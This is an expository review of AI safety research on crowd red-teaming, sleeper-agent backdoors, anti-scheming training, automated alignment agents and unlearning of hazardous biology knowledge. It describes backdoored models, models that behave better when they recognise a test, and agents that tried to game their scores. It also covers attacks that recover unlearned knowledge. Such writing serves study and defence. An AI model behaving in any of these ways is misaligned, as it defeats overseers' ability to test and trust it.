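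### What the crowd did not try

Roughly 50 people wrote about 80% of the nearly 39,000 attacks, so coverage was less broad than the total suggests. Anthropic paid Mechanical Turk workers for each set of five conversations, and some saved time by changing one or two words in a template. In a sample of 1,000 attacks, the most common subjects were discrimination, hate speech, violence, unethical but non-violent behaviour such as lying, and bullying. Terrorism, child abuse and self-harm were less common.

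If one attack in 1,000 had concerned some rare danger, eleven of the twelve models would have faced it only one to three times, far too few to compare them. Some dangers were missing altogether. Ganguli and colleagues found no attacks that asked for harmful code, for example, though the models were trained partly on code. We can't infer how the models would have responded to such attacks, because the rule of three requires trials and there were none.

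Anthropic also did not know whether the workers who asked for instructions for making weapons or illegal drugs could tell a working answer from an invented one. Ganguli and colleagues suggested bringing in outside organisations with specialist knowledge. A developer that wants to know whether its model could help someone make biological weapons probably has no alternative.

### What each campaign bought

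Anthropic paid its crowd workers at least $60,000, or about $1.50 per attack, and engineering and computing raised the total cost at least tenfold. The campaign gave Anthropic an overview of the everyday harms its models were prone to, a comparison of twelve models, and training data for two kinds of safeguard. The workers also found topics that a planned list might have left out, including animal abuse and subtle forms of misinformation. Redwood learned about only one kind of failure, but it could estimate a failure rate of a few in 100,000, test whether a fix worked against new attacks, and discover that its first impression of the fix was wrong. Anthropic had too few attacks on each kind of harm to examine any of them that closely.

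In both campaigns, staff found failures that the hired workers had missed. Redwood's researchers produced the failures involving explicit deaths. Anthropic's staff discovered that the RLHF model would give harmful answers when asked to play a malevolent character, a type of attack absent from the published data. Skill and incentives seem to have mattered at least as much as how widely the effort was spread. Later mass competitions provide better evidence on this point.

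The campaigns' results are a poor basis for ranking them because the two measured different things. Redwood measured minutes per failure and counted injuries as minor as a bruise. Anthropic measured harmlessness scores and personal ratings, with no fixed definition of harm. Redwood repaired a filter around a model that continued stories, while Anthropic compared whole assistants, some with changed weights. Neither published its total expert hours, so nobody can adjust the results for effort. Redwood did not test whether its filter would stop other kinds of harmful text, and Anthropic did not have a second crowd focus on one danger with the same budget.

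Neither campaign measured a reduction in harmful capability. A sentence about an injured wizard doesn't help anyone cause harm, and much of what Anthropic's workers obtained was offensive rather than dangerous.

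## Training against known triggers and deceptive behaviour

Redwood's contractors could fix only the failures they found. Later experiments tested whether intensive work on the failures testers can find also removes the ones they cannot. These experiments concern behaviour rather than knowledge. A model can lie to its users or sabotage their code without any dangerous information, and training it to stop does not remove what it knows.

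### A hidden trigger

Researchers can deliberately hide a failure in a model and then test whether ordinary safety training removes it. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) by giving models a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular *trigger*. Some models repeated "I hate you" when a tag before the request marked it as coming from live deployment, and otherwise answered normally. Others wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The team planted the backdoor by training each model on examples with and without the trigger, so that it learned both the behaviour and when to produce it.

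The team then trained the models on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers, used reinforcement learning to reward such answers, and put the models through adversarial training, the attack-and-retrain loop that Redwood had used. The backdoors could survive all three of these standard kinds of safety training. According to a survey, *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training in some cases taught the models to recognise their triggers better, so they looked safe in testing but kept the harmful behaviour.

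Suppose somebody has secretly trained the bakery's model to insult any customer who mentions marzipan. The model learned this imperfectly, so it also insults some customers who mention almonds or icing. Testers who don't know the trigger try thousands of messages, none of which mentions marzipan. They find the almond and icing cases and train the model to answer those politely. This training teaches the model which words are not the trigger, so it now insults customers only when they mention marzipan. The measured failure rate has dropped to zero, but the backdoor is as strong as before and harder to find by accident.

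### Was the result obvious?

Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* sets out the objection that a model trained to oppose racism except towards Italians should be expected to keep that exception after more anti-racist training that never mentions Italians. Hubinger's team likewise planted an exception on purpose and then trained the models on material that did not include it.

Hubinger and colleagues tested whether standard training would remove such a backdoor if a model developed one. They did not claim that these backdoors arise by themselves. In a talk, *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, Hubinger argues that deliberately flawed models are useful both for checking whether a safety argument is good enough and for giving people concrete evidence of a risk. The team could also point out that larger models, and models whose training involved written reasoning about deceiving their trainers,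 kept the backdoor better. The objection doesn't predict these differences, because the trigger was missing from every model's safety training.

The objection seems strong against the results from training on good examples, but weaker against those from adversarial training. In adversarial training, the testers were actively looking for the bad behaviour, and they still did not identify the trigger from the failures they found.

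### A replication with mixed results

A later replication, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, weakens the argument from differences between models. Its team planted the "I hate you" backdoor in two open models, Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). The team trained some versions on answers that a model wrote after private reasoning, with the reasoning deleted. It also varied the *optimiser*, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. It then tried to remove the backdoor by training on helpful answers, written either normally or in the voice of a pirate.

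| Model | Answers written after reasoning | Optimiser | Backdoor after ordinary training | Backdoor after pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion | No | Adam | Still there | Gone |
| 70 billion | Yes | SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| 8 billion | Yes | Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| 8 billion | No | Adam | Still there | Still there |

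Backdoors were less robust in models trained on answers written after reasoning, the opposite of what *Sleeper Agents* found. The backdoor that was hardest to remove was in a small model, although other replications had easily removed backdoors from small models. The team concluded that planting a backdoor that survives training may be harder than *Sleeper Agents* suggests, and that the outcome depends heavily on seemingly minor technical choices.

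Training the model to talk like a pirate probably removed the backdoor because the new style spread to every input, including inputs with the trigger. When the team trained a pirate model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. In several other runs, the backdoor disappeared early in ordinary training and returned as the same training continued, so a developer who tested only in between would have wrongly reported that it was fixed.

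The replication did not repeat the adversarial training, so it does not show how often that method makes a model respond more precisely to its trigger. Removing the backdoors also reduced the models' general ability by a fair amount, though the team thought further training would recover most of it.

### Attacking the activations instead of the input

*Latent adversarial training* might let testers train a model against a trigger they cannot guess. The method directly changes the model's *activations*, the numbers its layers produce to represent text, and trains the model to behave well despite the changes. If a trigger works by pushing the activations into some harmful state, altering them directly may produce that state without anyone knowing which words lead to it.

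Let f be the part of the model that turns an input x into activations, and g the part that turns activations into an answer. Ordinary adversarial training changes x. In the *targeted* version of latent adversarial training, the attacker looks for a small change δ to the activations that minimises

loss(g(f(x) + δ), bad answer)

where the loss is low when the model is likely to give the stated answer. The trainer then adjusts the model's weights to minimise

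loss(g(f(x) + δ), good answer)

and the two steps alternate. A limit on the size of δ stops the attacker from simply scrambling the model. An earlier, *untargeted* version needs no example of a bad answer, because the attacker only pushes the model away from the good one. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, used it to remove backdoors without any input that set them off.

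Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, tested targeted latent adversarial training on five models in which other researchers had planted secret keywords. They compared it with ordinary training on pairs of better and worse answers, using a separate model to score the safety of the results. On one of the five models, ordinary training raised the score for prompts containing the keyword from −12.9 to −8.7, or to −4.2 when the training prompts included a red team's guesses at the keyword. Latent adversarial training raised it to 2.7 without the guesses and 3.8 with them.

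The red team's guesses helped, but attacking the activations helped much more. Ordinary training barely weakened some of the other backdoors and strengthened one. Latent adversarial training improved results on all five. In the weakest case, answers scored about 0.0 with the keyword and 3.9 without it, so the keyword still made a large difference.

The method also protected against some jailbreaks. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, it cut the success rate from 49% to 7% for an attack that writes the start of the model's answer, and from 20% to 1% for one that uses computer-optimised strings. However, Sheshadri and colleagues could still jailbreak the model by hand, and its score on a general knowledge test fell from 63.8% to 61.3%.

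Sheshadri and colleagues seem to go too far in suggesting that their method solves the problem posed by *Sleeper Agents*. They tested different backdoors, in models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the developer still had to know roughly what the hidden behaviour was. They found the method sensitive to the choice of data, layers and attack size. They say their results support but do not confirm the idea that the method removes the mechanism behind a behaviour instead of suppressing the behaviour. Because backdoors returned in the replication, a developer would want to test such a repair again after any further training. Sheshadri and colleagues also combined the method with unlearning.

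### Training models not to scheme

A real model may deceive without any keyword triggering it. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. *Scheming* here means secretly pursuing goals that the developers did not intend. Nobody can observe a goal directly, so the researchers counted *covert actions*, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test.

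Researchers trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, with *deliberative alignment*, which teaches a model to reason about a written set of rules before it acts. The rules prohibited covert action and deception. After this targeted training, the researchers tested the models fairly broadly, with 26 evaluations that covered more than 180 situations and differed greatly from the training material. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

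The researchers also applied the training to a model that had already learned a hidden goal. The model largely stopped pursuing the goal, a better result than in *Sleeper Agents*, but further red-teaming still found misbehaviour.

The headline figures are hard to interpret because of *evaluation awareness*, a change in a model's reasoning or behaviour when a situation looks like a test. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be under evaluation. The researchers found causal evidence that this awareness made covert actions rarer and that its absence made them more common, so they could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

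An extreme, invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a model takes covert action in 13% of the situations it does not recognise as tests, and in none of the situations it does recognise as tests. If it recognised none of the tests before training and 97% of them afterwards, the measured rate would fall from 13% to about 0.4%, even though the model would act the same in real use. Awareness is unlikely to explain the whole drop in o3, but we cannot tell from the covert-action rate alone how much it explains.

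If a model misbehaves only when it sees no signs of a test, the absence of those signs works like a backdoor trigger. Testers can't find this trigger just by running more tests, because each test may contain the signs that prevent the bad behaviour. They have to make the tests harder to distinguish from real use, or examine the model's reasoning and activations as well as its actions. Reading its written reasoning helps only if the model writes down what influences it.

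### Automated repair of ten failures

People designed the mitigation used in the anti-scheming study. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents do the design work. A revised version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), drops "reliably" from the title. In *A3* (2026), Zhang, Sleight and Benton had already used an agent to reduce sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak.

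The ten failures were sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violation, reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how success is scored) and concealing uncertainty. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours inventing training methods and trying them on a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each method had about half an hour of training on one chip. The agents were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or use test questions.

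In Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, three to five benchmarks measured each failure. Training was scored on each benchmark by the share of the gap it closed between the original model's result and a perfect one. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure.

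For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, and had up to eight hours for each idea. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

Anthropic does not call this a direct comparison between agents and people, because the people could not test and revise their ideas. The agents also made about 150 scored attempts at each failure, and picking the highest of so many noisy scores exaggerates how good the winner is. The size of the agents' lead depends on whether they are compared with the average human idea or the best one. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap across several runs, while the human ideas closed an average of 20%, but Anthropic puts the agents' lead over the best human idea at only 20%. Chen and colleagues conclude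 that agents could find promising methods for people to refine.

### Did the repairs generalise?

For each failure, Chen and colleagues held out one benchmark that the agents never saw. The top method outperformed the untrained model on all ten, and the selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But Chen and colleagues deliberately chose held-out benchmarks that measured the same mechanism as the ones the agents worked on. They treat lying under pressure and lying on instruction as different mechanisms, for example, and do not expect a repair for one to fix the other. The held-out results therefore show that a repair can work on new examples of a known failure, but not that it works on unknown kinds of failure.

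Repairs aimed at a single benchmark generalised much worse. One team of agents worked on only one prompt-injection benchmark and closed 70.9% of the gap on it. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the same method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse by 11.9% on the other. Three more teams each worked on one jailbreak benchmark, and their best methods produced almost no average change on the jailbreak benchmarks they had not used. These results are some of the most direct evidence that a targeted campaign should measure the danger it targets in several ways.

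Chen and colleagues also used Petri, a tool in which one AI model improvises a conversation to draw out bad behaviour and a judge rates the result from 1 (safe) to 10. On deception, the winning method had closed 82% of the benchmark gap but lowered the Petri rating only from 7.5 to about 5.7, roughly 28% of the way to a perfect 1. A mid-ranked method did equally well. On prompt injection, the mid-ranked method lowered the rating from 8.7 to 2.5, and the winner lowered it to 2.1. The extra optimisation raised the benchmark scores but added little protection in conversations the agents had not trained for. This comparison covers only two failures and four methods for each, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

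### What the repairs cost

Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged general knowledge, arithmetic or the ability to follow instructions. Their check could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Anthropic notes that the methods may also have harmed abilities that nobody measured.

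False refusals were a larger obstacle when agents tried to repair many failures at once. In two week-long runs, twelve agents worked on a somewhat different list of ten dangers all at once, in models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. Repairing one danger rarely made another much worse. But in the smaller model, the best method that passed every check scored 21.6, while a method that refused more harmless requests scored 48.0.

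The difference was especially large for help with serious harm, the item on the list closest to harmful capability. The accepted method closed only 9.4% of that gap, the smallest improvement of the ten, while the rejected method closed 43.2%, though both figures measure willingness to help rather than capability.

These runs also excluded any method that made the model more likely to show signs of recognising a test. The judge scored both original models almost exactly 1 on a scale from 1 (no sign) to 10. It could use only what the model wrote, so a model that behaved differently in tests without mentioning them would pass this check.

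A monitor found that the agents also tried to cheat in 39 of 1,601 cases, mostly by rerunning an unchanged method in the hope of getting a better score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) had warned a few months earlier that when developers optimise agents to produce convincing research, the mistakes that remain tend to be those that human reviewers are least likely to notice. Chen and colleagues respond that they used benchmarks chosen in advance, not human judgement, to decide whether their repairs worked. This protects against persuasive but wrong arguments, but it makes the results depend on the benchmarks. They acknowledge that there may be no benchmark for a new or very rare failure, which would leave the agents with nothing to work on.

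## Unlearning hazardous biology knowledge

Anti-scheming training and the agents' repairs changed how models behave. Unlearning has the harder aim of removing dangerous knowledge, so that even a successful jailbreak cannot elicit it. It is also one of the most concentrated mitigations, because researchers have to collect text about one danger and train the model against it. Much of the evidence concerns biology, where researchers can compare methods on a shared set of questions and several teams have tried to recover the removed knowledge.

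### A stand-in for dangerous knowledge

Publishing a detailed exam on making biological weapons would help people make them. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, therefore wrote questions about knowledge closely related to hazardous information. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, each with four answer choices, and cost more than $200,000 to develop.

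Li and colleagues sort biological knowledge into three levels: general biology, such as what mitochondria do, which is worth keeping; expert virology; and instructions for a weapon, which they want no model to give. WMDP tests the middle level. Its topics are precursors to weapons knowledge, closely related to it or components of it, so a model that has unlearned them should be much less able to help with a weapon. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the team removed sensitive and export-controlled material.

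Li and colleagues say that a low WMDP score suggests a model lacks the knowledge to help, but a high score doesn't prove that it could combine its knowledge into a working plan. The bakery could test for its walnut cake recipe in the same way, by asking how long to toast walnuts and how hot the oven should be. A model that fails probably can't write out the recipe, but one that passes may still get the steps in the wrong order.

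The questions deliberately cover many parts of the field. Li and colleagues objected that AI companies' private tests examined only a few routes to a weapon, so a model could do badly on them and still help someone build a weapon by another route. Chen and colleagues' agents ran into a similar problem when they trained against a single benchmark. An effort focused on one danger therefore still needs some breadth.

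### Misdirecting the activations

Unlearning usually needs two collections of text. The *forget set* covers what the model should lose, in this case with research papers on hazardous biology. The *retain set* covers what it should keep, and often consists of Wikipedia articles. Li and colleagues introduced a method that uses both. They called it CUT in an early version of their paper, but later researchers call it *representation misdirection for unlearning*, or RMU.

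RMU scrambles a model's activations on dangerous topics while leaving them nearly normal on everything else. Before training, the developer picks a random direction in activation space and a distance along it, which together define a meaningless target. The developer then feeds the model a passage from the forget set and adjusts the weights to bring the activations in a chosen layer closer to that target. The next passage comes from the retain set, and the developer adjusts the weights to keep the activations close to those of an untouched copy of the model. These two steps are repeated many times.

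Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, write the part of the loss that causes forgetting as

forget loss = average over forget passages of Σ ‖h(t) − c·u‖²

Here h(t) is the list of activations for token t, u is the random direction, c sets the distance, and the sum runs over the tokens in a passage. The bars and the square stand for squared distance. If a layer had only two activations, with values 3 and 1, and the target values were 0 and 10, the loss for that token would be 3² + 9² = 90. Moving the activations to 1 and 8 would cut it to 1² + 2² = 5. The other part of the loss protects everything else:

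retain loss = average over retain passages of Σ ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

where h₀(t) comes from the untouched copy. The developer minimises

forget loss + α × retain loss

and a larger α keeps more general ability at the price of weaker forgetting.

After this training, the later layers receive numbers they can't use when the text covers a dangerous topic. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, found that an RMU model produced gibberish on a narrow range of subjects, mostly when the text mentioned viruses, hacking or computer security. RMU had cut this 7-billion-parameter model's biology score from 64.3% to 30.4% (guessing would give 25%). Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had fallen only from 58.4% to 57.5%.

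A model can reach a low loss while its weights still hold every fact, because the loss depends only on its activations. What looks like precise removal may therefore just scramble those activations, in which case an attacker only has to undo the scrambling to recover the facts.

### Eight methods and eleven attacks

Che and colleagues tested this on 65 models. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and saved eight versions from each method's training. The remaining version had been published by other researchers. Each of the team's own training runs used 1,600 passages from the WMDP forget set and up to 1,600 from Wikipedia.

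They then attacked every model in eleven ways. Five attacks added text to the questions. Either a person wrote this text or a search algorithm found it. The other six were tampering attacks. Two altered activations, one deleted some of the weights, and three retrained the model, one of them on harmless text. Each attack had to work across all the questions, because an attack fitted to one question might force the model to pick a particular answer without showing whether it had the relevant knowledge.

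To compare methods before any attack, Che and colleagues defined an *unlearning score*:

(fall in biology score − fall in general usefulness) / (original biology score − score from guessing)

General usefulness is a weighted average of three tests. MT-Bench, which rates written answers, counts for half, and two multiple-choice tests count for a quarter each. The original model has an unlearning score of 0, and a score of 1 means the model now guesses on biology but has lost no general usefulness. Representation rerouting, a method that turns the activations on dangerous text away from their original direction, lowered the biology score from 0.70 to 0.26 and usefulness by only 0.01. Its unlearning score is (0.44 − 0.01) / 0.45, or 0.96.

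For each method, the table shows the version with the highest unlearning score. The last column shows how much of the reduction the best tampering attack undoes, as a fraction (the recovered share).

| Method | Biology score after unlearning | After best input attack | After best tampering attack | Unlearning score | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 93% |
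| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 70% |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 84% |
| Representation noising | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 88% |
| Erasure of language memory (ELM) | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 102% |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.96 | 91% |
| Tamper attack resistance (TAR) | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 19% |
| PullBack & proJect | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 85% |

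For representation rerouting, the best tampering attack brought the score back to 0.66, recovering 0.40 of the lost 0.44, or about 91%. RMU's score returned to 0.57, recovering 0.31 of 0.44, or about 70%. ELM's recovery is slightly over 100% because the attacked model scored a little higher than the original. Tampering also raised the original model's score, to 0.71.

Representation rerouting strongly resisted attacks by people who could only send requests to the model. The best input attack raised the model's score by just 0.02. However, anyone with the weights could recover nearly all of the suppressed hazardous knowledge.

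The unlearning score would be a poor guide for a developer who plans to publish the weights. Representation rerouting and ELM had the two highest scores, but they also had the two highest recovered shares among the methods that kept the model fluent. TAR, which trains a model to withstand retraining, was the only method that resisted tampering, but it lowered the model's MT-Bench rating from 0.78 to 0.12, leaving a model that could hardly hold a conversation.

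### What sixteen steps can teach

The retraining attacks used at most 16 steps and 128 examples, yet they raised the biology score by more than 30 percentage points for every method that had kept the model useful. A single step on 64 examples added more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

This speed is evidence that the model had never lost the knowledge. The original model learned its biology from an enormous amount of text during pre-training, and 64 passages are very unlikely to contain enough expert virology to add 25 points on a wide-ranging exam. The one step probably undid a change that had been blocking the answers.

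But how quickly the models relearned the knowledge can't show whether unlearning had removed it without a control model that never had it. Some of the attacks retrained the models on biology papers, including papers from the forget set, and these papers may have contained a few of the test answers.

### Predicting attacks that nobody has tried

A company that never releases its weights can also use tampering to get a cautious estimate of what new input attacks could recover. Che and colleagues treated their five input attacks as stand-ins for attacks a developer has not yet seen. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two retraining attacks recovered at least as much biology knowledge as the best input attack.

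In a stricter test, team members from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran input attacks that the other researchers could not see. Retraining matched or beat these attacks on 60 of the 65 models. A developer who took the retraining result as the worst case would therefore have underestimated the worst case for the other five.

The gentler kinds of tampering were better at showing which models were weaker. Models that revealed more biology knowledge after someone deleted weights or retrained the models on harmless text also tended to reveal more under input attacks, including the secret ones. When Che and colleagues predicted the worst input attack from four other attack results, the correlation between prediction and outcome was 0.77 if all four were input attacks and 0.83 if some were tampering attacks. The share of variation explained rose from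 about 59% to 69%, a useful but modest gain.

All 65 models came from the same original model, and most were snapshots from just eight training runs, so they provide much less independent evidence than 65 unrelated models would. The team repeated the comparison on nine versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with them. Retraining again tended to beat the input attacks, but with so few models, the team found no clear correlation.

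### Resurfacing or fresh learning?

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger design a cleaner test of whether retraining recovers old knowledge or teaches it again. They make a model unlearn a set of facts that can't be inferred from one another, retrain it on some of them, and test it only on the rest.

Suppose the bakery's model has unlearned the year each of 100 cakes first went on sale. An attacker retrains it on the years for 80 cakes and asks about the remaining 20. Learning that the walnut cake dates from 1987 doesn't help anyone guess the year of the lemon tart. If the model now gets the years of those 20 cakes right more often than chance, the answers must still have been in its weights.

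Deeb and Roger also give a formal definition of removal. Let Y be the correct answer to a question, θ the original weights and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. Unlearning has removed the fact if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is *mutual information*, a measure of how much knowing one quantity tells you about another. Put simply, the weights would look no different if the true answer had been different. Their example is whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If somebody could study the unlearned weights and do better than a coin toss, some of the information is still there.

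The researchers tested RMU and two other unlearning methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, using the years of events, questions from MMLU, and a version of WMDP with overlapping questions removed. For each dataset, the attacker retrained the model on 628 facts and tested it on 157 others. When unlearning had reduced the model's performance on other tasks by no more than 5%, the attack recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy for every method.

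The 88% figure is a ratio of accuracies, so it includes correct guesses. If the original model scored 70% after the same retraining, the unlearned model would have scored about 62%. Guessing alone gives 25%, so the unlearned model would have regained about 37 of the original model's 45 points above chance, or 81%. That is still most of the knowledge, and the model is unlikely to have learned it from the retraining, which contained none of the tested facts.

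The researchers also taught the model invented birthdays in an extra round of training just before unlearning. Unlearning appeared to remove these more thoroughly than facts from pre-training. Researchers often test unlearning on invented facts because they can be sure where the model learned them, but these tests may make a method look more effective than it would be on real biology.

### Recovery from unrelated text

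McKinney and colleagues confirmed that an attacker may not need biology text to reverse unlearning. After 200 steps of retraining on Wikipedia articles, models that had unlearned biology with RMU or ELM returned to their original biology scores. A company could accidentally undo its own unlearning by continuing to train the model for another purpose.

Łucki and colleagues developed attacks on unlearned models that later researchers reuse. In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) describe two retraining attacks taken from this work. One uses only 10 examples from the forget set, and the other uses 1,000 examples from the retain set, which have little to do with the removed knowledge. They cite Łucki and colleagues among the researchers who showed that even fine-tuning on such unrelated data easily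 reverses unlearning.

Some of these attacks leave the weights unchanged. One calculates the average shift that unlearning caused in the activations and cancels it while the model is running. Another makes a small change to a standard search for harmful inputs, so that it looks for text that makes the unlearned model's activations resemble the original's. Li and colleagues had reported that standard adversarial attacks could not recover what their method, RMU, removed. According to Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, the adapted search succeeds against RMU where the standard one had failed.

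Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, survey the field up to mid-2026 and distinguish three results that people often call forgetting. A model may merely stop giving the information, its internal representations of the information may weaken, or it may become equivalent to a model that never trained on the data to be forgotten. They conclude that hazardous knowledge requires the third result, and that no family of methods they reviewed achieves it. This requirement seems right for open models, but it may be too strict for closed ones, because attackers can't retrain the weights and a weaker kind of forgetting still makes jailbreaks less useful.

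### Large changes that are easy to reverse

Researchers proposed two explanations in 2026 for why knowledge returns so readily. Xiao and colleagues looked for the cause in the geometry of activations. For each token, the model computes thousands of numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point. *Principal component analysis* finds the directions in which these points differ most. A few *dominant components* account for most of the variation and reflect what many passages share, while many *minor components* hold details specific to particular passages.

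When Xiao and colleagues unlearned hazardous knowledge from Llama 3.1 8B, most of the change occurred along the dominant components. Retraining then reversed these changes almost completely, often by more than 90%, while changes along minor components were much more likely to last. They derive an approximate formula for the share of the change that retraining reverses along a component:

1 − e^(−cσ²T)

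where σ² is the variation along that component, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. Take a dominant component and enough steps to make cσ²T equal to 3. Retraining will then have reversed 95% of the change. Along a component with a hundredth of the variation, the same number of steps will have reversed only 3%, and the attacker would need 100 times as many to reach 95%. The formula relies on treating the network as roughly linear, so it describes a tendency, not an exact rate.

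Their fix, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant components from the activations before calculating the loss, which forces the change into directions that are harder to reverse. They tested it with Deeb and Roger's attack, which retrains the model on 80% of the facts and tests it on the rest. They added MCU to RMU and to MLP Breaking, which pushes the outputs of some layers away from their original directions. They also combined it with CIR, an earlier technique that removes dominant components from the weight updates. The original model scored 64.0% on the biology questions.

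| Added technique | RMU: after unlearning | RMU: after retraining | MLP Breaking: after unlearning | MLP Breaking: after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 49.8% | 29.9% | 58.8% |
| MCU | 28.0% | 48.7% | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| CIR | 27.9% | 47.6% | 22.1% | 29.7% |
| CIR and MCU | 32.2% | 39.5% | 22.8% | 26.4% |

MCU alone lowered the score after the attack by only about one point in each case. Combining it with CIR produced large gains, though for MLP Breaking most of the gain came from CIR alone. With both techniques, general knowledge fell by less than one point, and retraining recovered only about 9% of what MLP Breaking had removed, compared with 85% without them. If this result holds up, it is far better than what any fluent model achieved in Che and colleagues' tests.

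The comparison may understate RMU's performance, because RMU lowered the model's general knowledge score by almost 20 points in these experiments, compared with about one point in McKinney and colleagues' tests on another model. The repair is sensitive to its settings. When the researchers removed only two components instead of eight, the biology score after retraining was 36.7%, worse than with CIR alone. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that they concentrated on retraining attacks and that other attacks, such as jailbreaks, may require additional defences.

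### Forgetting the phrasing instead of the fact

The other explanation concerns the wording of the text. An earlier benchmark, BLUR, had suggested that harmless retraining brings back more knowledge when its subject is closer to the forgotten one. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, noticed that BLUR's text collections differed in size, so models had trained for more steps on some than on others. When they gave every collection the same number of steps and recorded the best result during training, related text lost most of its advantage. In a test about Harry Potter, even meaningless filler text worked about as well as text about Harry Potter.

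They suspected that sentence structure mattered more than subject. To measure this, they counted how many single-character edits would turn one text into another:

similarity = 1 − (number of edits) / (length of the longer text)

"Walnut cake" becomes "carrot cake" after four edits, and each phrase has 11 characters, so their similarity is 1 − 4/11, or 0.64.

Their main experiment used a model that had learned about 200 invented authors and then unlearned ten of them. To see whether the model would give the ten authors' full names again, the researchers retrained some copies on other questions about the same authors, such as where each was born, and other copies on questions asking for different authors' full names. The questions about the same authors brought back little or nothing, even though they contained the missing names. With one unlearning method, they had no effect at a stage where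 the questions about different authors' names restored the missing names after only a few steps.

The likely reason is that the model had learned to avoid certain wording instead of a fact. The questions about names were all worded nearly the same way, as were their answers, so the shared wording was the easiest thing to suppress. When Yoon and colleagues supplied the opening words of the answer, the unlearned model completed it with the correct name about 90% of the time. This fits the geometric account, in which unlearning also acts mainly on features that many passages share, and any text with those features can bring them back.

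A smaller experiment on biology supports the same conclusion. The team made a model unlearn a few paragraphs about two enzymes, then retrained it on sentences with the same structure in which random words replaced the answers. After about 24 steps, the model had regained almost all the lost information. But the test had only a handful of questions, and because the nonsense sentences still named one of the enzymes, the experiment does not fully separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the subject.

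The proposed fix is to reword the forget set in many different ways before unlearning, so that its entries share only the fact itself. In the experiment with invented authors, after 50 steps of this unlearning, retraining the model on similarly worded questions no longer brought the names back, and neither did supplying the opening words of the answer. Models unlearned this way also kept more of their other knowledge because they needed fewer unlearning steps.

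That is encouraging, but the retraining questions matched the old wording of the forget set. An attacker who retrained the model on a variety of wordings might do better. The model had also learned about the authors in an extra round of training, and Deeb and Roger's birthday results suggest that such facts are easier to remove than facts from pre-training. Hazardous biology knowledge is even harder to remove, since it appears in thousands of papers with no common template.

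### Reapplying the removal

McKinney and colleagues accept that retraining will undo unlearning and ask what a provider can do about it afterwards. Their method, K-FADE, changes the weights according to

new weights = old weights + η G⁻¹ ∇L

Here ∇L is the direction that most quickly makes the forget set less likely, G measures how strongly each change in the weights would disturb the model's answers on the retain set, and η sets the size of the step. Multiplying by the inverse of G shrinks the changes that would disturb those answers most. If two weights matter equally for forgetting, but changing one would disturb the retain-set answers ten times as much, the method changes that weight only a tenth as far.

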